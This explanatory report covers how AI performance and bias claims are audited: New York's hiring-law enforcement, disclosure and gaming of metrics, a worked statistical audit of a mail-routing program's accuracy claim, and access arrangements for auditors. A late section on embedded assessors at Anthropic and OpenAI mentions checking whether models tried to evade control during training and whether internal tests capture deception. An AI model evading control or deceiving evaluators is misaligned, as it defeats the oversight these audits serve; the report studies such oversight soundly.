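In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. Three quarters of the test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

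The city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The city declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, and would not commit to investigating all the violations the Comptroller had found.

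Enforcement may still become stricter. In a November warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the department's priorities.

### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Partnership on AI accepts that a detailed specification could help a competitor copy a model whose workings are hidden. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian who was refused information on how a system calculated rent subsidies, because the system belonged to another company.

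This objection is much weaker for information about testing. A competitor could not rebuild a model by learning that its developer split the data by patient and tested the model on 300 cases from two hospitals. Secrecy can justify withholding the model, and also the test cases if other developers might train on them, but it rarely justifies withholding a description of the test.

Privacy is a stronger objection where groups are small. Another example in New York's rule includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median for "culture fit". If all four had scored below it, the published table would have revealed this about each of them to anyone who knew they had applied. The 2% exception does not prevent this, because the employer still has to publish the number of people in the group and their rate. Merging small groups would protect their members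 but hide how the tool treats each group.

Testing for bias requires sensitive data, because an auditor can't compare results across racial groups if nobody has recorded race. The EU's 2026 amendments address this by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cobbe and colleagues warn, however, that recording everything can turn accountability into surveillance.

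Publishing a metric can also make it a target. Partnership on AI cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A vendor that wants ratios above 0.8 can improve its tool, or it can look for a period, set of employers or test dataset that gives better ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite other researchers who call the second approach "discrimination-hacking". Withholding the ratio would remove the incentive to do this, but readers would lose the evidence. Requiring the vendor to justify its choice of data at least lets readers see which approach it may have taken.

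Companies can bury important facts in a mass of trivial ones, so more disclosure is not always better. Cobbe and colleagues recommend giving each audience the information it needs in a form it can use. The AI Act's three levels roughly follow this principle. But under the Act, a customer who suspects a bad data split has to persuade an authority to request the file.

### Whether disclosure has changed practice

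The AI Act's high-risk rules can't have produced results yet. *Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced hiring discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor, because no one knows which employers use the software the law covers.

There is some evidence that official guidance has changed what medical device companies report. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 public summaries on 17 points, such as whether they described the test data, and found an average score of 3.3. Summaries written after the FDA and its partner agencies published principles for machine learning in 2021 scored about 0.9 points higher than earlier ones. That gain is small, and reporting might have improved without the guidance. The scores also don't measure the quality of the devices.

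The best evidence that publishing results can improve products comes from outsiders who named the companies they tested. *Gender Shades* reported in 2018 that programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions, and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misidentified the gender of 31.4% and 22.5% of these women, respectively.

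Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies may have been improving as well. The three named companies also knew what kind of photographs the test contained and may have prepared for it. Even so, customers could compare the companies because the first study reported figures for the same group on the same photographs. New York's employers each publish their own figures, based on data that they or their vendors supplied.

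## How an auditor checks a performance claim

Even full disclosure gives readers only the developer's account of its test, so an auditor compares that account with evidence. Suppose a vendor offers a city a program that reads incoming letters and sends each to the right department, and advertises it as "98% accurate". An auditor can check the claim in seven steps.

1. Restate the claim with its target population. From the brochure, the contract and the instructions for use, the auditor tries to write a sentence that a test could prove wrong, such as "Of the letters this city receives, the program sends 98% to the department that should answer them." The claim fails if the vendor can't say which letters the 98% refers to, or if it refers to a different kind of text, as Workado's figure did.

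2. Trace the goal to the label, and the label to the metric. The auditor needs the vendor's labelling instructions and a sample of labelled letters for experienced clerks to check. The label may turn out to be the first department that received a letter, even if that department had to pass it on. The clerks may also find that 5% of the labels are wrong. A program that agrees with 98% of such labels must repeat at least three fifths of the mistakes, so its true accuracy is at most 97%.

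3. Compare the test cases with the cases in use. This takes the dates, sources and exclusion rules of the test set, and counts of each kind of letter both there and in the city's recent post. If 15% of the city's letters are handwritten and the test set had none, the 98% covers only the other 85%. Accuracy on all letters could then be anywhere from 83.3% to 98.3%.

4. Inspect the split and the preprocessing code. The auditor needs the code, a list of the letters in each part, and a record of how many versions the vendor scored on the test set. Perhaps the same landlords' form letters are in both the training and the test data, and the score drops to 90% when the auditor splits the letters by sender. The program might still do well with new senders, but the 98% is no longer evidence that it will.

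5. Recompute the score from the raw outputs. The vendor supplies a file with one row per test letter, giving the program's answer, the label and the version of the model. Suppose the test set had 1,000 letters but the file has only 960 rows, because the vendor dropped 40 unreadable scans. The program was right about 941 letters, which is 98% of 960 but 94.1% of 1,000.

6. Vary the metric, the threshold and the unit of counting. For this, the file must also contain the program's confidence in each answer and show which pages belong to which letter. If the vendor counted pages and the errors are independent, a program that is right about 98% of pages gets all five pages of a letter right only 90% of the time. The program may also pass doubtful letters to a clerk, and the vendor may have left those out. A claim that holds only for a way of counting that doesn't match the city's use is no help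 to the city.

7. Test a fresh sample. The auditor needs recent letters that the vendor could not have used in development, and correct answers from people who have not seen the program's. The claim fails if a program that was right 98% of the time would be very unlikely to do so badly.

A clear result in the last step can settle whether the claim is true, even if the vendor refuses access to its code. The earlier steps help explain a shortfall, and if the claim fails at one of them, a new test may be unnecessary.

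### Two hundred recent letters

The auditor draws 200 letters at random from the 10,000 that the city received last month, and finds that the program sent 186 of them to the right department. The estimated accuracy is 93%, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from about 89.5% to 96.5%, which excludes the claimed 98%. A program that was right 98% of the time would make about four mistakes in 200 letters, and it would make 14 or more in about one of every 17,000 such samples.

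This refutes the claim for last month's letters in this city. The vendor may have measured 98% correctly on some other collection.

The result also depends on the clerks' answers. If they concede that the program's choice was defensible in seven of the 14 errors, and the auditor accepts all seven as correct, seven errors remain. A program with an accuracy of 98% would make seven or more errors in 11% of samples, so the auditor would not reject the claim. The auditor should therefore decide how to treat disputed letters before anyone sees the program's answers.

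The program directed all 30 handwritten letters in the sample of 200 correctly, but its error rate on handwritten letters could still be almost 10%. A program that misdirected 10% of them would get 30 out of 30 right 0.9³⁰ = 4.2% of the time. In general, after n cases without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate for handwritten letters is below 2%, the auditor would need about 150 of them without a mistake. A random sample of 200 letters will not contain that many, so the auditor has to draw more handwritten letters separately.

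### The burden of proof

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. Like a legal presumption, the null hypothesis stands until the evidence refutes it, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it.

If the city presumes the vendor's claim is true, it could reject the claim after eight or more errors in 200 letters, because a program with 98% accuracy makes that many in just under 5% of samples. This rule is lenient, since a program that is right only 95% of the time would make seven errors or fewer, and so pass, in about 21% of samples.

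The city could instead assume that the program's accuracy is no higher than 98% and ask the vendor to prove otherwise. At the same level of confidence, the vendor would succeed only if the program made no errors in the sample. Even a program that is right 99% of the time would get through only 13% of samples without an error.

With 200 letters, then, the presumption decides the outcome whenever the program makes between one and seven errors. A larger sample is fairer to both sides. With 1,000 letters, the city could allow up to 27 errors with about the same risk of rejecting a true claim, and a program that is right 95% of the time would pass in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

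### Who draws the sample

Suppose the program misdirected 700 of last month's 10,000 letters. If the vendor may choose the 200 letters for the audit, it can easily find 200 that the program got right. Even if the auditor chooses them at random, the vendor can influence the result by first removing letters from the list. If it removes 520 letters as "unreadable", and the program misdirected all of them, the program was right about 9,300 of the remaining 9,480, or 98.1%. A random sample from this shortened list would confirm the vendor's claim.

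An honest vendor can cause the same problem. Its records may omit letters that crashed the program, or its staff may pick clean scans because they seem more typical.

The auditor should therefore draw the sample, using a complete list of letters. Here, the auditor could take the list from the city's mailroom and compare its length with an independent count, such as the number of envelopes scanned. The vendor must fix the model version before the draw and should not learn which letters are in the sample until the program has processed them. Letters for which the program gave no answer stay in the sample.

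Auditors often have to work with whatever data they are given. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe in *Access Denied* that organisations mostly grant access to data on their own terms, not according to what the auditor needs.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | Whether the claim is specific and its figures are consistent | Whether the figures are true |
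| Queries only | How the system handles any case the auditor submits | How the vendor got its score, and which cases the system receives in use |
| Outputs with labels | The score for any metric, threshold, unit or group | Whether test cases influenced the training, and whether the file is complete |
| Full access to data and code | Leakage, duplicates and the effect of each preparation step | Whether future cases will resemble past ones |

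An auditor can refute a performance claim from documents alone but cannot confirm one that way, because a written description doesn't prove that the developer followed it. The drone study's description of its data, for example, was enough to prove that the same people were in the training and test sets.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least query access. Querying the system gives the auditor evidence of how it behaves, not just what the developer wrote about it. Queries do not expose the model's inner workings, and the same test works on any type of model. The auditor can also try invented cases before the system goes into use. For the city, however, query access is useful only if the auditor has letters for which they know the right answers. The auditor should also submit some of these letters through an ordinary customer account, in case the vendor treats the auditor's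 queries differently.

Cen and Alur note that query access can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not provide the evidence needed for legal action. They still think auditors often don't need full access to everything a developer did, because an audit method that many auditors can use can't be tailored to every system.

An auditor can find a serious problem using only a model's outputs and the matching labels. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores through a public records request, matched them with later arrests, and reported that the error rates differed between Black and white defendants. COMPAS's developer and some academics disputed the analysis. Zaccour and colleagues think such disputes arise largely because auditors have too little access, and that better access could prevent them.

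### How degraded data distorts an audit

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much an auditor's findings depend on the quality of the data. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend within three years, using the records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict who had public health insurance, using survey records of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They set aside 30% of each dataset for a simulated audit, which compared how the model treated two racial groups.

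For the parole model, the auditor measured the difference between the groups in the share of people predicted to reoffend. For the insurance model, the auditor measured the average difference in true-positive and false-positive rates. Zaccour and colleagues repeated the audit over 100 random splits and used the 95% interval from the complete audit data as a reference. Both models had fairly small gaps between the groups, so the researchers also created versions with large gaps by changing which group people belonged to. They then degraded the audit data in five ways.

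| Change to the audit data | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| 70% of the cases removed | Only 68% of the estimates fell within the reference interval |
| Features removed | Weak features mattered little, but without an important one, large gaps looked smaller |
| Values removed for the disadvantaged group only | Equal treatment looked unequal, and large gaps looked smaller |
| Artificial records in place of real ones | At most 8% of the estimates fell within the reference interval, and real gaps shrank or disappeared |
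| Random noise added to the totals | Estimates stayed accurate unless the noise was strong or the sample small |

Small samples could even reverse the finding. When the parole model's rate of predicted reoffending was seven percentage points higher for Black people, the model appeared to disadvantage white people in over 10% of the 1,000-case samples and 25% of the 500-case samples. The usual formula gives lower figures for a single random sample, about 1% and 5%. The study's repeated resampling may explain part of the difference.

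Missing features cause errors only if the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records, not if the file already contains the model's predictions. An auditor who doesn't know the full list of features can't tell that one is missing. Missing values are easier to notice, but even very small amounts caused errors. When 1% of the values of the five most important features were missing for the disadvantaged group, only 72% of the estimates stayed within the reference interval, although the auditor would often still have reached the right conclusion.

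Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a program that imitates the statistical patterns of real ones. Companies and some regulators see them as a way to share detailed data without exposing anyone. But one well-known generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair in every case, regardless of the true gap. Zaccour and colleagues therefore advise against using synthetic data for fairness audits.

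The noisy totals protected privacy with much less loss of accuracy. The method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called ε controls the amount of noise. At ε = 0.5, the noise changes each count by two people on average, and at ε = 0.05, by 20. With 1,000 cases, ε had to be at least about 0.5 for reliable results, but with more than 5,000 cases, 0.05 could be enough.

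Total counts of right and wrong decisions can be enough to support a legal case. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables of these totals in 2021 when it examined the tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But an auditor who receives only totals must trust the organisation's counts, and can't test another threshold or look for the cause of a gap. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing such totals routinely while still giving auditors access to individual records.

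They also considered auditors who have records and outcomes but no predictions. Such an auditor can train a copy of the model if they know its type and settings. With the same number of test cases, the copies gave results about as reliable as the real predictions. But training the copies used 70% of the auditor's data, and a wrong assumption about the settings could make the results misleading.

The experiments tested each fault separately, but real audit data may have several at once. They also measured gaps between groups instead of overall accuracy. Some lessons still apply to the city's letters, because a vendor that supplies a small or incomplete file can make its program look better while appearing to cooperate.

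### Testing without handing over data or model

The vendor may refuse to give the auditor its model, and the city may have no right to give the vendor its citizens' letters. There are still several ways to run the test.

A secure computing environment is a closed system in which the auditor can analyse the data and the model but can't take anything out until someone has checked it. Zaccour and colleagues quote a proposal by British regulators for a "third-party sandbox" of this kind, in which outside experts would examine companies' algorithms. The main costs are the secure machines and the staff who check what leaves them. The auditor also has to be sure that the model in the environment is the one the vendor sells.

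Special processors can help with this by running a program in a sealed part of memory that even the computer's owner can't read, and signing a statement of exactly which program ran. This usually slows the test only moderately, but everyone has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to break this protection.

In remote data science, the auditor sends questions to the organisation's computers and receives only totals with noise added. Zaccour and colleagues cite a study in which Chen and others examined recommendation systems this way. The study worked because the companies cooperated, and the method requires companies to let the auditor ask a wide enough range of questions.

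A cryptographic proof of a score removes the need to trust the vendor's computers. It would work like this in the city's case:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the vendor can't change the model later without the two failing to match.
2. The auditor draws the sample and sends the letters to the vendor.
3. The vendor runs the model and returns the answers with a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can use this proof to check that the committed model produced the answers, without learning anything else about the model.
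4. The auditor checks the proof and compares the answers with the clerks' answers.

If the letters must also stay secret from the auditor, whoever holds them can commit to them and their labels in the same way. The proof can then cover only the score.

Checking such a proof is quick, but producing it can take thousands of times as much computing as running the model. At 1,000 times the computing, a one-minute test would take almost 17 hours. This may be acceptable for a small credit-scoring model, but it makes a long test of a large language model very expensive.

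The proof also covers only the calculation. A vendor could prove that its program was right about 98.1% of the 9,480 letters on the shortened list, but this would not reveal the 520 missing letters, any wrong labels or any copies of the test letters in the training data. It also wouldn't show that the city's computers run the committed model, unless the vendor keeps supplying proofs while the program is in use.

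### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies make some safety claims that outsiders can't check just by querying the model, such as the claim that a model did not try to evade control during training. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the announcement and gives the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

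In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a narrower task. Transluce, for example, will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, a check of construct validity. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and are quoted at greater length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

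| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may have removed from a report | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
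| What the assessors may say about it | Whether they think the removal was justified | How it affects their conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto publication by METR. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication or remove information. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce will give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the information withheld from readers.

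In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

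An auditor's broad access does not guarantee that readers will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

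These disputes began before the assessors started work. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. A third person said that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

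### Who pays, and what counts as a pass

Cen and Alur distinguish three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors work for the organisation, external auditors are hired by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are not hired by it. Auditors under New York's hiring law are usually external. An external auditor whose clients often fail their audits may lose business to one whose clients don't, even if nobody asks for a favourable result.

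Anthropic does not pay METR, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and its funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding a better arrangement.

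Refusing payment removes only one kind of dependence. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their assessors, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and any request it makes for more access. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. AI auditing has no established counterpart to the public bodies that inspect financial auditors, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States.

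An auditor also has no general standard for passing. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but AEF-1 covers only the conditions under which assessors work and does not set a level of performance that a model must reach. Cen and Alur contrast AI with the American car industry, where manufacturers must disclose their cars' fuel economy and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures.

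Until AI has such a standard, a buyer can write its own into the contract. The city could require that an auditor it has chosen draw 1,000 letters from the mailroom's list, that two clerks decide the right department for each letter without seeing the program's answer, and that the vendor refund the price if the program misdirects more than 27.
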